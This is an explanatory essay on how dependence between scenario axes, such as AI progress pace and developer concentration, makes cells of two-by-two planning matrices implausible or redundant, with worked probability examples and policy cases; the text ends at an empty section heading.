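# Dependence between AI scenario axes and the collapse of two-by-two matrices

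## How a two-by-two scenario matrix works and what it assumes

A two-by-two scenario matrix is a planning tool for describing several possible futures. A group picks two open questions that matter to its plans and gives each question two contrasting answers. It then writes a story of the future for each of the four combinations of answers. Consultants spread the method among large companies from the 1980s on. Governments and international bodies now apply it to artificial intelligence, where the open questions include how fast the technology will advance and who will control it.

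The four stories cover the possible futures well only if each question could go either way regardless of how the other turns out. When the answer to one question largely settles the other, one or two of the combinations may describe a very unlikely world, which leaves the group with fewer than four realistic alternatives. Many questions about AI seem to depend on each other in this way.

A critical uncertainty is a factor that is important to the plan and hard to predict. Each axis of the matrix represents one critical uncertainty, and the contrasting outcomes at its two ends are its poles. Each cell combines one pole from each axis.

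### Scenarios and forecasts

Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, found more than two dozen definitions of "scenario" in the literature. They settled on a broad one, in which a scenario is a description of a possible future state, a story of how such a state might come about, or both. A scenario describes only what could happen, whereas a forecast states what will happen, or at least the odds. Scenarios normally come in sets, so that readers prepare for more than one future.

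Pierre Wack, who directed scenario work at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s, thought forecasts were dangerous because they are so often right. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasters usually assume tomorrow will resemble today, so their forecasts fail at turning points, when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

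Wack thought some future events were predictable, and he called them predetermined elements. For example, anyone who has seen heavy rain on the upper Ganges can forecast that the river will flood downstream within days. He wanted planners to separate these elements from the real uncertainties before writing any scenarios.

An organisation can use both scenarios and probability forecasts. In 2023 and 2024, the OECD had an expert group exploring AI scenarios. Meanwhile, its foresight unit set up a separate exercise to estimate the probabilities of future AI benefits and risks. It planned to compare the experts' estimates with those of people who had a good forecasting record but no special knowledge of AI (OECD, 2024).

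### The procedure

*Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* (Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, 2023) sets out a standard version of the two-by-two matrix method in eight stages. Its example is a fictional mining company that sells rare-earth metals to makers of electric-car batteries and wants to know what it will be worth in five years.

1. The group fixes the question and the time horizon.
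2. It lists driving forces, meaning anything that could make a difference to the answer, such as electricity prices or the spread of charging stations.
3. It joins causally related forces into clusters and draws how each cluster leads to a single outcome, for instance the number of electric cars sold. It keeps the clusters that matter most.
4. It gives each remaining factor two extreme but plausible outcomes. For car sales these are 20 million and 100 million.
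5. It ranks the factors by uncertainty and takes the top two. The uncertainty that counts, in the view of Derbyshire and colleagues, is whether the outcome will land nearer the low extreme or the high one. The second factor in their example is the Bank of England's base rate, somewhere between −2% and 15%.
6. It crosses the two factors to make four cells.
7. It collects descriptive notes for each cell.
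8. It writes four narratives, with events in order and an account of who did what and why.

The UK government's facilitation worksheet, *Scenarios* (2024), allows a little over three hours for a workshop covering the later stages. Participants start from at least ten critical uncertainties and turn each into a line between opposite outcomes. They sort the lines into two categories, such as technological and social, vote for the most significant line in each, and cross the two chosen lines to form the matrix. They then spend fifteen minutes describing each of the four resulting futures, and name them later.

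Neither procedure has a step for checking whether the two chosen axes are independent. Clustering gives a little protection as a side effect, since closely related forces tend to end up in the same cluster, and sorting by category may do the same. A base rate of 15% would make car loans expensive and, in Britain at least, hold down car sales, so one corner of the mining company's matrix is less likely than the others. The example matrix in the UK worksheet crosses a short or long pandemic with cross-border collaboration or nationalism. The short-pandemic end of the first axis already includes decisive responses and fast vaccine development, and collaboration would presumably help with both.

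### From Shell to the default method

The word "scenario" came into planning through Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation who wrote imagined accounts of nuclear war. The screenwriter Leo Rosten suggested the name, according to the magazine strategy+business. Wack was working for Shell's French company when he became interested in Kahn's approach, and the first Shell exercise he describes was a four-cell matrix. Its axes were the availability of natural gas, which could be large or small, and French oil regulation, which could liberalise or stay the same.

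Wack was disappointed that crossing two obvious uncertainties produced only simplistic and conflicting strategies. The useful work came afterward, when his team studied how the uncertainties affected one another and learned which outcomes were inevitable. A later round of global oil scenarios similarly showed that some outcomes that had looked uncertain were impossible. For Wack, then, the main thing to discover was how the factors were linked.

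Accounts differ on how the matrix spread from there. Bishop and colleagues credit Wack with creating the approach. For *Living in the Futures* (2013), Wilkinson and Kupers, both formerly of Shell, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the company's scenario operation and concluded that such matrices were never core to its practice. They trace Shell's association with the matrix to Peter Schwartz, who ran the scenario team in the early 1980s and then promoted the matrix at a consultancy, Global Business Network. Their account is better supported, and it fits Wack's lukewarm report of his French experiment. Derbyshire and colleagues also say the method was developed at Global Business Network, because managers in the 1980s were busier and had smaller strategy budgets.

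Low cost, simplicity and Schwartz's 1991 bestseller, *The Art of the Long View*, largely explain why the matrix became the default. Bishop and colleagues catalogued 23 techniques for building scenarios and judged that the matrix had the right mix of sophistication and ease for a professional audience, though they regretted that most practitioners did not know the alternatives existed. A set of four scenarios also has no middle one for managers to treat as a best guess, which Wilkinson and Kupers report they were tempted to do when Shell's planners offered three. But Bishop and colleagues thought it almost impossible to capture the uncertainties of the future in two dimensions.

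### Pace of AI progress crossed with concentration

Suppose a government department wants to plan for AI up to 2030 and chooses two axes. One is the pace of AI progress, and the other is concentration, meaning how few developers or states hold the most capable AI.

Pace is arguably a critical uncertainty. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) treats it as plausible that progress could stall, slow, continue or accelerate through 2030. The department might group stalled and slowing progress as "slow" and continuing and accelerating progress as "fast". If later evidence ruled out a slowdown before 2030, pace would become one of Wack's predetermined elements and the department would need another axis.

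In June 2024, some of the OECD's experts raised the issue of concentration by asking for more work on the power of those who control computing resources. In this example, "concentrated" can mean that one or two developers hold the most capable systems, and "dispersed" can mean that a dozen or more developers, in several countries, hold comparable ones.

| | Concentrated | Dispersed |
|---|---|---|
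| Fast | Runaway leader: one or two developers pull further ahead each year, and governments bargain with them much as they would with a foreign power. | Crowded sprint: a dozen developers in several countries advance quickly together, and no single regulator can reach them all. |
| Slow | Closed shop: progress flattens, and one or two incumbents keep their position through their hold on chips, data and customers. | Common tool: progress flattens, followers draw level, and capable AI becomes an ordinary product with many suppliers. |

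Some published scenario sets vary both how far AI advances and who leads, but do not include every combination. *AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios*, a report on how well placed the G7 countries are to use AI, has four scenarios: flat AI, US-led AI, multipolar AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of task. US-led and multipolar AI differ in who leads, but flat AI and AGI each appear only once, without separate concentrated and dispersed versions. A list can leave out combinations that seem pointless or far-fetched, but a two-by-two matrix has to include them because it pairs each pole of one axis with both poles of the other.

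### The OECD's matrix of 2024

A real AI matrix shaped a meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group on 15 and 16 October 2024. Canada and Greece chaired the discussion, which was informal, and nobody could attribute remarks to a speaker. Non-member countries, business and trade unions joined the first half, on the futures of global AI governance. The members then met to consider what those futures meant for the OECD. According to the OECD (2024), scenarios structured the whole event, and the OECD (2025) later recorded that scenarios from the expert group on AI futures were a key input.

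One axis was safety and responsibility, and the other was inclusion and access. According to the OECD, global governance can give each more or less priority. In the ideal cell, AI is trustworthy and benefits everyone. In the worst cell, neither goal is achieved. In the other two, governments pursue one goal at the expense of the other.

Unlike pace and concentration, these axes are goals that governments can choose to pursue. That suits a meeting of governments, whereas the mining company had no control over interest rates. The axes also sort the cells into good and bad futures. Wilkinson and Kupers report that Shell generally avoided this, on the view that people learn nothing from an ideal future and don't want to explore a terrible one.

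The phrase "at the expense of" implies a trade-off between safety and access. If more safety always meant less access, the ideal cell would be out of reach and the matrix would have at most three cells. By including the ideal cell, the OECD assumed that the trade-off is avoidable. This assumption about how the two axes relate may well be right, but drawing the grid does not establish it.

### Three senses of independence

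People who want the two axes to be independent can have different things in mind.

Two axes are logically independent if no combination of their poles is a contradiction. If one axis runs from a single leading developer to many, and the other from no rivalry among leading developers to fierce rivalry, one cell contains a contradiction: a single leader in fierce rivalry with other leaders. Pace and concentration are logically independent. For example, there is no contradiction in a dozen developers all advancing quickly.

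Causal independence means that neither axis affects the other. Pace and concentration may well not be causally independent, because fast progress might help a leader pull away, or a concentrated field might slow down for lack of competition.

Probabilistic independence is about information: knowing the outcome on one axis tells nothing about the other. In symbols,

P(concentrated | fast) = P(concentrated | slow) = P(concentrated),

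where the upright bar means "given". The probability of a cell is then just the product of its poles' probabilities, so that P(fast and concentrated) = P(fast) × P(concentrated).

Two axes can be independent in one sense but not in another. Suppose the price of computing power affects both how fast AI advances and how many firms can afford to compete. The pace of progress would then be evidence about market concentration, even if neither affected the other. Conversely, one axis can affect the other in two opposing ways that cancel out, so that knowing one doesn't change the odds of the other. If the axes are probabilistically independent and every pole has some chance of occurring, no cell contradicts itself, because each cell's probability is the product of two positive numbers. Logical independence also means that no cell contradicts itself, but it doesn't determine how likely each cell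 is.

Practical guides use different senses of independence. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, tells teams to pick drivers that do not overlap in scope or effects, which is closest to the logical and causal senses. *2x2 scenario matrix*, a guide from the consultancy Mutomorro, calls for forces that are not directly correlated, which is the probabilistic sense.

Two parts of UNDP's advice are also in tension. UNDP tells teams to look for drivers with cascading effects on other forces, because these tend to have high impact, and then to find two that don't affect each other. But ranking drivers by impact will tend to put the most entangled ones first. One of UNDP's sample axes, for AI adoption, runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption", which ties speed to equity within a single axis. The axis therefore can't represent rapid but uneven adoption, which is close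 to the runaway-leader cell above.

The matrix requires logically independent axes, since nobody can write a coherent story for a contradictory cell. But logical independence is not enough. In Shell's early years Wack let his team consider any scenario that logical reasoning could not render implausible, and he later decided, according to Wilkinson and Kupers, that this generated too many. Both poles of each axis must also remain plausible whichever pole of the other axis occurs. This is much weaker than full causal or probabilistic independence. One axis can influence the other, and one cell can be likelier than its neighbour, as long as no cell becomes implausible. How much an implausible cell matters depends partly on what the matrix is for, and Ramírez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method*, found two distinct interpretations of the matrix even among planners of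 the same school.

Judging whether something is a realistic possibility means judging its likelihood, but scenario builders usually decline to assign probabilities. Wack and his colleague Ted Newland insisted that scenarios be plausible but avoided giving odds. Derbyshire and colleagues explain that Shell avoided probabilities because they require a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, which nobody can draw up for the distant future. They add that a probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. For example, someone who has studied two tennis players and expects an even match will give each a 50% chance of winning, and so may someone who has never heard of either.

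Those are fair reasons to distrust precise figures, but people can judge dependence without numbers. Calling a scenario "plausible" is already a rough judgement of its likelihood. The department in the example could ask its experts whether news of faster progress would change their view of how many developers will hold the best systems in 2030. If it would, the experts believe the axes are dependent, and the department still has to find out whether the effect is strong enough to make one of the four scenarios implausible.

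## What dependence does to the four cells, in numbers

The department can turn its experts' judgement into a probability for each cell. Suppose they put the chance of fast progress at 50%. They also put the chance that one or two developers will hold the best systems in 2030 at 80% if progress is fast and 40% if it is slow. These figures, like all the AI probabilities below, are illustrative and separate from the evidence on how pace and concentration relate.

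Those three numbers fill in the whole matrix. The probability of a cell is the chance of its pace multiplied by the chance of its level of concentration given that pace:

- Runaway leader (fast, concentrated): 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- Crowded sprint (fast, dispersed): 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10
- Closed shop (slow, concentrated): 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20
- Common tool (slow, dispersed): 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

The two concentrated cells add up to an overall probability of 0.60 for concentration. If the axes were independent and had the same overall probabilities, the crowded sprint would have a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Dependence halves that to 0.10, but a government should probably still prepare for a future with a one-in-ten chance, so all four cells remain usable.

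The overall probabilities on each axis only loosely constrain the probabilities of the four cells. With fast progress at 0.5 and concentration at 0.6, the crowded sprint could have any probability from 0 to 0.4. Meyer (2009) gives the general limits in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*: the probability of two outcomes together is at most the smaller of their separate probabilities, and at least their sum minus one (or zero, if that is negative). Workshop participants who rate each uncertainty separately therefore still have to rate the combinations.

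### Three cells, or two

Now suppose that fast progress requires concentration, perhaps because only one or two developers could afford it. The chance of concentration given fast progress rises from 0.8 to 1, and the crowded sprint becomes impossible. The other three cells remain, because slow progress can still occur with or without concentration.

The direction of the requirement determines which cell empties. If concentration required fast progress, the closed shop would disappear instead. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a requirement of this kind in a simplified model of the 1973 oil crisis, where an oil embargo can stay in force only while the producers' cartel acts together. A matrix that crossed embargo or no embargo with a united or divided cartel would lose only the cell that combines an embargo with a divided cartel, leaving three.

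If fast progress and a concentrated field each require the other, only two of the four cells are possible. Fast progress must then be exactly as likely overall as a concentrated field, and the matrix has only one uncertainty.

| | Runaway leader | Crowded sprint | Closed shop | Common tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent axes | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The experts' figures | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
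| Fast requires concentrated | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Fast if and only if concentrated | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

### Axes that come in degrees

Pace and concentration are matters of degree. Suppose the department scores each possible future on pace, X, and concentration, Y, and scales both scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the scores have a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. One number, the correlation r, then describes their dependence. It runs from −1 to 1, and the scores are independent when it is 0.

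The simplest way to get four cells is to split each axis at its median, so that "fast" means the faster half of possible futures and "concentrated" the more concentrated half. The probability of each matching cell (fast and concentrated, or slow and dispersed) is then

1/4 + arcsin(r) / (2π),

where arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. Each mixed cell has whatever remains of one half. Meyer traces the formula to Stieltjes in 1889, although it usually goes by the name of Sheppard's theorem, as *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) points out.

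The formula comes from geometry. The concentration score can be written as Y = rX + √(1 − r²)Z, where Z is a normal score independent of X. A plot of Z against X is a round cloud centred on zero, so the share of the cloud inside any wedge drawn from the centre is the wedge's angle divided by 360 degrees. The futures with both X and Y above zero fill a wedge of 90 degrees plus the angle whose sine is r. With r = 0.8, that extra angle is about 53 degrees, so the wedge spans about 143 degrees and contains about 0.40 of the futures.

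That leaves 0.10 for each mixed cell, even though a correlation of 0.8 is strong by most standards. The probability of each mixed cell falls below 0.05 only when r passes 0.95.

A single figure can sum up how evenly the probability is spread. Ecologists use it to count species when some are common and others rare. If the cells have probabilities p₁ to p₄, the effective number of cells is the exponential of their entropy:

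N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where an empty cell adds nothing to the sum. N is 4 when the cells are equally likely and 2 when two equally likely cells hold all the probability.

| Correlation r | Each matching cell | Each mixed cell | Effective number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 2.8 |

The experts' yes-or-no matrix has an effective number of 3.6, and the version in which fast progress requires concentration has 2.8. A correlation of 0.95 therefore spreads the probability about as unevenly as a strict requirement that empties one cell, even though the correlation leaves all four cells possible.

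### Why extreme poles fail sooner

Scenario writers rarely describe a future that is slightly faster than the median. The eight-stage procedure uses extreme outcomes as poles, and UNDP also tells teams to use opposite extremes. Teams judge each extreme on its own axis before combining extremes across axes.

Suppose the poles are the outer tenths of each axis. "Fast" now means the fastest tenth of possible futures, and "dispersed" means the least concentrated tenth. If the axes are independent, the crowded sprint has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100. If r = 0.8, it is below 1 in 39,000, which takes four steps to show:

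1. The top tenth of a normal score starts at 1.28 and the bottom tenth ends at −1.28. A crowded sprint needs X above 1.28 and Y below −1.28.
2. The difference X − Y must then be more than 2.56.
3. For jointly normal scores, X − Y is also normal. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 + 1 − 2r = 0.4, so its standard deviation is about 0.63.
4. A difference of 2.56 is thus about 4.05 standard deviations above the mean. A normal variable goes that high less than once in 39,000 times.

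This bound is generous, because it also counts futures in which the difference is large but one of the scores is not extreme, such as X = 3 and Y = 0. Integrating numerically over the corner itself gives about 1 in 670,000. The same calculation for other poles shows how quickly the mixed corners shrink:

| Poles | Independent | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 1 in 4 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 10 |
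| Outer quarters | 1 in 16 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 640 |
| Outer tenths | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,350 | 1 in 670,000 |

Positive dependence makes the matching corners more likely. With poles in the outer tenths, the chance that a future is both very fast and very concentrated rises from 1 in 100 under independence to about 1 in 18 at r = 0.8. The two matching corners then hold almost all the probability in the four corners, so the matrix is much like the two-cell case even though neither outcome strictly requires the other.

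Extreme poles also leave out most of the future. If the poles are the outer tenths of each axis, the four corners cover 4% of the probability when the axes are independent and about 11% when r = 0.8. In *N-Factorial Scenarios*, Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024) make the related criticism that scenario axes are usually continuous and so don't divide the possibilities into mutually exclusive and exhaustive categories. Splitting each axis at the median does produce such categories, but they include many moderate futures that make poor stories.

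The choice of poles affects the result of a rule that Roth and colleagues quote from Wright and Cairns (2011). Under this rule, two factors are not independent if a team finds one of their four combinations implausible. The team could then merge them into one factor and use a third as the second axis. But when the poles are the outer tenths, each corner has a probability of only 1 in 100 even if the axes are independent, and a team might well call that implausible. Four plausible cells don't show that the axes are independent either, since a median split at r = 0.8 also produces them. Before replacing an axis, a team could try less extreme poles. At r = 0.8, moving from outer tenths to outer quarters makes a mixed corner about a thousand times more likely.

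The figure of 1 in 670,000 is unreliable for a real pair of AI axes because it depends on the normal distribution far from its centre and on knowing r. Suppose the experts see a 10% chance that the axes are independent and a 90% chance that r is 0.89. The overall correlation is still 0.8, but the mixed corner has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the axes are independent (0.1 × 0.01). The probability of an extreme cell can therefore depend more on how sure the experts are that the axes are linked than on how strong they estimate the link to be.

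The normal distribution may also give the wrong probabilities for the matching corners. Meyer shows that it has no tail dependence, which means that the chance that an extreme score on one axis comes with an extreme score on the other falls towards zero as the poles become more extreme. At r = 0.8 that chance is about 56% for the top tenth and 38% for the top hundredth. Some real quantities are more tightly linked than this at the extremes, such as share prices, which tend to crash together. If a very fast AI takeoff would almost certainly leave one developer in charge, a joint normal distribution fitted to ordinary years would understate the probability of that corner.

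### A correlation of zero

A correlation measures only how well a straight line describes the link between two quantities, so it can be zero when they are strongly dependent. Suppose progress is equally likely to be slow, moderate or fast. In a slow world only the incumbents stay in the market, and in a fast world the leader pulls away, so the market is concentrated in both. At a moderate pace followers keep up and the market is dispersed. If slow, moderate and fast progress are scored −1, 0 and 1, and the matching levels of concentration are scored 1, 0 and 1, the correlation is zero, because concentration falls as much from slow to moderate as it rises from moderate to fast.

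But anyone who knew the pace would know the level of concentration for certain. If the department used slow and fast as its poles, both dispersed cells would be empty, leaving a two-cell matrix despite a correlation of zero.

Zero correlation proves independence in two special cases. One is a pair of yes-or-no axes, because once the overall odds on each axis are fixed, the correlation determines all four cells. The other is a joint normal distribution, which requires more than each axis following a bell curve separately. According to *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010), linear correlation is a natural measure for jointly normal risks and a wider family of similar distributions, but modern risk management needs an understanding of dependence that goes beyond it. There is no particular reason to expect AI uncertainties to belong to that family. Asking experts about each cell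 directly is safer than asking them for one correlation.

### Implausible cells and redundant cells

All these calculations concern how likely a cell is. A cell can also be redundant, meaning it adds little because its story and policy lessons are nearly the same as another cell's. Abdelwahed and colleagues distinguish these faults by treating plausibility as a property of one scenario, which is plausible if it can happen, and differentiation as a property of the whole set, whose members should differ in structure rather than be variations on one base case.

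Their oil model has two drivers, whether the cartel stays united and whether the region goes to war. They develop two of the four combinations: a war followed by an embargo, and a divided cartel in a peaceful region. They leave out the other two because an analyst would find them less insightful. One of these, a united cartel in a peaceful region, was plausible, since it matched Shell's own surprise-free scenario at the time and was roughly what people expected.

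The effective number of cells, N, doesn't account for cells that lead to the same decision. Suppose pace and concentration are independent and all four cells have a probability of 0.25, so that N is 4. If the department is deciding only whether to set up an emergency team for sudden jumps in capability, it may reach the same answer in both slow cells, the closed shop and the common tool. If so, they count as one cell for that decision, with a probability of 0.5, and N falls to 2.8.

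A policy stress test is a practical way to check whether two scenarios are different enough to keep both. In the UK Government's *The Futures Toolkit*, each group takes one scenario and decides whether each policy option would be robust, redundant or in need of modification in that world. The facilitator records the verdicts in a table with a row for each option and a column for each scenario. Two identical columns would suggest that one of the two scenarios is redundant, at least for the options listed. In the toolkit's sample table, with three options and four scenarios, every column is different.

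Whether cells are redundant depends on the decision. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) compares its own library of crisis scenarios with the five possible worlds in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*. In a first-pass assessment, it finds that every crisis fits at least two of the five worlds, so someone preparing for a particular crisis may not need to know which of the matching worlds is coming. The paper adds that if the best strategy turned out to be the same across scenarios, a government could act before agreeing on how likely each one was. The differences between the worlds could still matter for other purposes, such as planning for jobs or trade.

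The two faults also need different treatment. Deleting a cell with a probability of 1 in 1,000 removes very little of the total probability. If a redundant cell has a probability of 0.3, the planner should merge it with its neighbour and add their probabilities, because deleting it would remove almost a third of the total.

### Three sources of dependence

The axes may be dependent because one affects the other, because something else affects both, or because their definitions overlap. Each case needs a different repair, but the experts' four probabilities aren't enough to identify which one applies.

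Suppose first that fast progress directly causes concentration, because a leader can use its best system to build the next one before rivals catch up. Concentration is then partly a result of pace and belongs in the description of the fast scenarios. The department could keep pace as an axis and replace concentration with something that pace doesn't determine, such as whether governments make leaders share their advantage. A policy that slowed progress would also make the field less concentrated.

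Slowing progress might not have that effect if both outcomes have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in which the leading man and leading lady of a theatre troupe sometimes fall ill on the same night because they eat at the same restaurants. On one night in ten the food is tainted, and each actor then has an 80% chance of falling ill. On other nights each has a 10% chance, so each is ill on 17% of nights overall. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are in fact ill on 7.3%. Once the state of the food is known, one actor's illness gives no further information about the other's.

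For pace and concentration, the common cause could be the price of computing power, as the food was in the earlier example. The department could make the price an axis, or fix it at one level for all four scenarios if it is predictable enough. At a given price, pace and concentration would then be independent, provided nothing else links them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a second common cause would leave some correlation after the first was fixed. Grouping a cause with many levels into two broad categories can also leave some, so an axis with only "cheap" and "expensive" computing might not remove all of the dependence.

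Two axes can be dependent because their definitions overlap, even if neither affects the other. For example, UNDP's sample pole of "Rapid, equitable adoption" would overlap with an axis about who benefits from AI. A cell that combined that pole with benefits for only a few would contradict itself.

The overlap can be harder to see when the axes are measurements. Suppose the department measures pace by the leading developer's capability in 2030, L, and concentration by the leader's margin over the next developer, L − F, where F is the next developer's capability. L is then part of both axes. Even if L and F were independent and equally variable, the correlation between L and L − F would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. For jointly normal scores split at their medians, each mixed cell would have a probability of 1 in 8, half the probability under independent axes, solely because of the choice of measures.

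Changing the scenarios cannot fix this, because the problem is in how the department measures pace. If it instead uses the average of the two developers' capabilities, (L + F)/2, pace and the margin are correlated only if L and F have different variances.

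## The view that axes must be independent

On the strictest view of the matrix, the department should never have paired pace with concentration. This view holds that two axes must be independent before anyone writes a story, and that a team should repair or replace any pair that isn't. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the Government Office for Science's set of five scenarios for British policymakers, includes this requirement in its glossary, along with the requirement that axes capture the most important uncertainties.

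The main argument for requiring independent axes is that a planner can usually work with only four scenarios and wants them to cover as much of the future as possible. If the axes are independent and split at their medians, each scenario covers a quarter of the probability. The UK Government toolkit gives a similar reason for drawing the two axes from independent categories, which is to make the scenarios contrast with each other.

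Dependent axes can also produce the same story several times. Serious Insights, a consultancy, found this when it worked on the future of learning with the University System of Georgia. Its candidate axes included closed or open sources of learning, scheduled or just-in-time teaching, and degrees or portfolios as credentials. Each turned out to be a proxy for the others, even though they sound like different subjects, and crossing any two gave similar stories in all the quadrants. The firm advises throwing such a matrix away.

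A scenario that could not happen wastes the team's time, because they still have to test their plans against it. Wright, Cairns and Goodwin write in *Teaching scenario planning* that judging m strategies against n objectives in p scenarios takes m × n × p evaluations. With five policies, four objectives and four scenarios, the department would need 80 evaluations, and 20 of them would be for the impossible scenario. *Teaching scenario planning* adds that people facing this many judgements tend to take shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important objective.

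### The rule of Wright and Cairns

Roth and colleagues quote a rule from Wright and Cairns (2011) that applies the requirement. If any of the four combinations is implausible, the team merges its two factors, A and B, and adds a third, Factor C, from its earlier chart of impact and predictability.

In their version, Wright, Cairns and Goodwin apply the rule when one or at most two of the four pairings fail. The result of merging depends on which ones:

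- If one pairing fails, three remain, but the merged axis has only two poles. One viable future loses its place.
- If two diagonally opposite pairings fail, the other two become the poles of the merged axis and nothing is lost.
- If two pairings in the same row or column fail, one pole cannot occur whichever way the other factor turns out. That factor is not really uncertain, so the team should drop it instead of merging it.

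Teams merge some factors before they reach this check. In one exercise, six students listed 81 factors that might affect health and education in sub-Saharan Africa and spent about an hour sorting them into eight clusters. Wright and colleagues required that arrows of cause or sequence connect every factor in a cluster to every other, directly or through intermediate factors. But factors in different clusters could also influence each other, so the team still had to check the final pair.

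### Four repairs for pace and concentration

If the department decides that the crowded sprint, to which its experts gave a probability of 0.10, is implausible, it can repair the matrix in at least four ways. Whichever it chooses, it should then check the new pair of axes.

The department could merge the two axes into one, with the runaway leader and the common tool as its poles, and cross it with a third factor, such as whether the public accepts or resists AI. The UK government's Net Zero Society project used broad axes of this kind. One of them, growth and technological progress, combined productivity, the price of low-carbon transport and investment in new buildings.

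If the department merged the axes, it would lose the closed shop as well as the crowded sprint. The experts' figures give these two scenarios a combined probability of 0.30. If fast progress and concentration each required the other, both scenarios would have a probability of zero, and the department would lose nothing by merging.

The department could **replace one axis**. It could keep pace as one axis, use public acceptance as the other and describe concentration within the stories. The slow stories could have either kind of field, which leaves room for the closed shop. The department should keep pace or concentration as an axis, depending on which matters more to its decisions. A competition authority, for example, might keep concentration and drop pace.

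The price of computing power, suggested earlier as a common cause, probably doesn't explain these experts' figures. High prices would tend to slow progress and increase concentration by shutting out small developers, whereas the experts expect concentration to go with fast progress.

A better candidate is whether ever-larger training runs, the computations that produce new models, keep yielding large gains. If they do, progress is fast and only the richest developers can keep up. If they don't, progress slows and followers catch up. Suppose each outcome has a 50% chance, with these consequences:

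| | Chance of fast progress | Chance of a concentrated field |
|---|---|---|
| Larger runs keep paying off | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Larger runs stop paying off | 0.10 | 0.35 |

If pace and concentration are otherwise unrelated, these numbers reproduce the experts' matrix exactly. For example, the runaway leader has a probability of 0.5 × 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.40.

The department could now use the payoff from larger runs as one axis, but it would need a third factor for the other. Crossing the payoff with pace would make the dependence worse, because the two mixed cells would have a probability of only 0.05 each. A cause is often more closely tied to each of its effects than the effects are to each other.

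Serious Insights recommends an exercise that could help a team find a common cause. The team lists the reasons that events might move towards each end of each axis, then looks for causes unique to each quadrant. A reason that appears under both "fast" and "concentrated" may be a common cause.

**Redefine one axis as what remains uncertain.** The department could keep pace and change the second axis to whether the field is more or less concentrated than that pace would lead one to expect. Suppose it measures concentration by the share of advanced AI computing power that the two largest developers control. The experts' middle estimate, which they think the true share is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, is 80% if progress is fast and 50% if it is slow. The four stories might then use these shares:

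| | More concentrated than expected | Less concentrated than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% | 65% |
| Slow | 65% | 35% |

By construction, the field has an even chance of being more concentrated than expected, whether progress is fast or slow. With fast and slow progress equally likely, each cell has a probability of 0.25. This holds for any distribution, so the department needn't assume a bell curve.

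The columns are hard to read, though, because a share of 65% counts as less concentrated than expected in a fast world and more concentrated than expected in a slow one. Policymakers already use some relative scales. The Government Office for Science scores capability from 1 to 5 relative to the present and to what is plausible by 2030, so a score of 1 still means systems substantially more capable than today's. But the department would also lose the crowded sprint it started with, a fast world in which the top two hold only 35%.

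### Cutting 25 factors to nine

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, applied a version of the requirement in its 2025 scenario set, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. It identified 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine, using a filter it called causal independence. The nine were supposed to be as independent of each other as possible in cause and effect, so that each would add something different to the scenarios.

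The centre's filter removed factors from both ends of the causal chain. It removed upstream factors, such as a public backlash, a shortage of training data and a disruption of Taiwan's chip supply, because they mattered mainly for what they would cause. It removed downstream factors because they were mainly results of other factors. Job losses, for instance, depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. The remaining factors included automated AI research, a clear front-runner among developers, an escalating rivalry between the US and China, and a binding international safety agreement.

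Removing downstream factors does reduce repetition. Removing upstream ones can hide the reason that the remaining factors are linked. At least three of the discarded factors would, on the centre's own reasoning, affect two of the factors it kept:

| Discarded upstream factor | Effects on factors the centre kept |
|---|---|
| Public backlash | Makes automated AI research less likely, by stopping developers from scaling up, and a safety agreement more likely |
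| Weak information security at AI companies | Makes powerful downloadable models more likely, through leaks, and helps China narrow the US lead |
| Disruption of Taiwan's chip supply | Makes automated AI research harder to reach and US–China rivalry more likely to escalate |

Each is a common cause, like the tainted food that sickens the theatre troupe in Reichenbach's example. It still affects both remaining factors when it is left off the list.

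The nine factors also influence each other directly. The centre expects powerful downloadable models to limit how far any one developer can pull ahead, and it later ruled out as unrealistic an arms race without automated AI research. Two of the factors are linked by definition. A clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of its competitors, while a narrow US lead means the top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one. If the front-runner is American, the US lead cannot be narrow. A filter for cause and effect can easily miss this link because neither factor causes the other.

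The nine factors are therefore less repetitive than the original 25, but still not independent. The centre claimed only that they were as independent as possible, and it was not building a two-by-two matrix, where one implausible pairing eliminates one of the four scenarios.

### How the UK government redrew its axes

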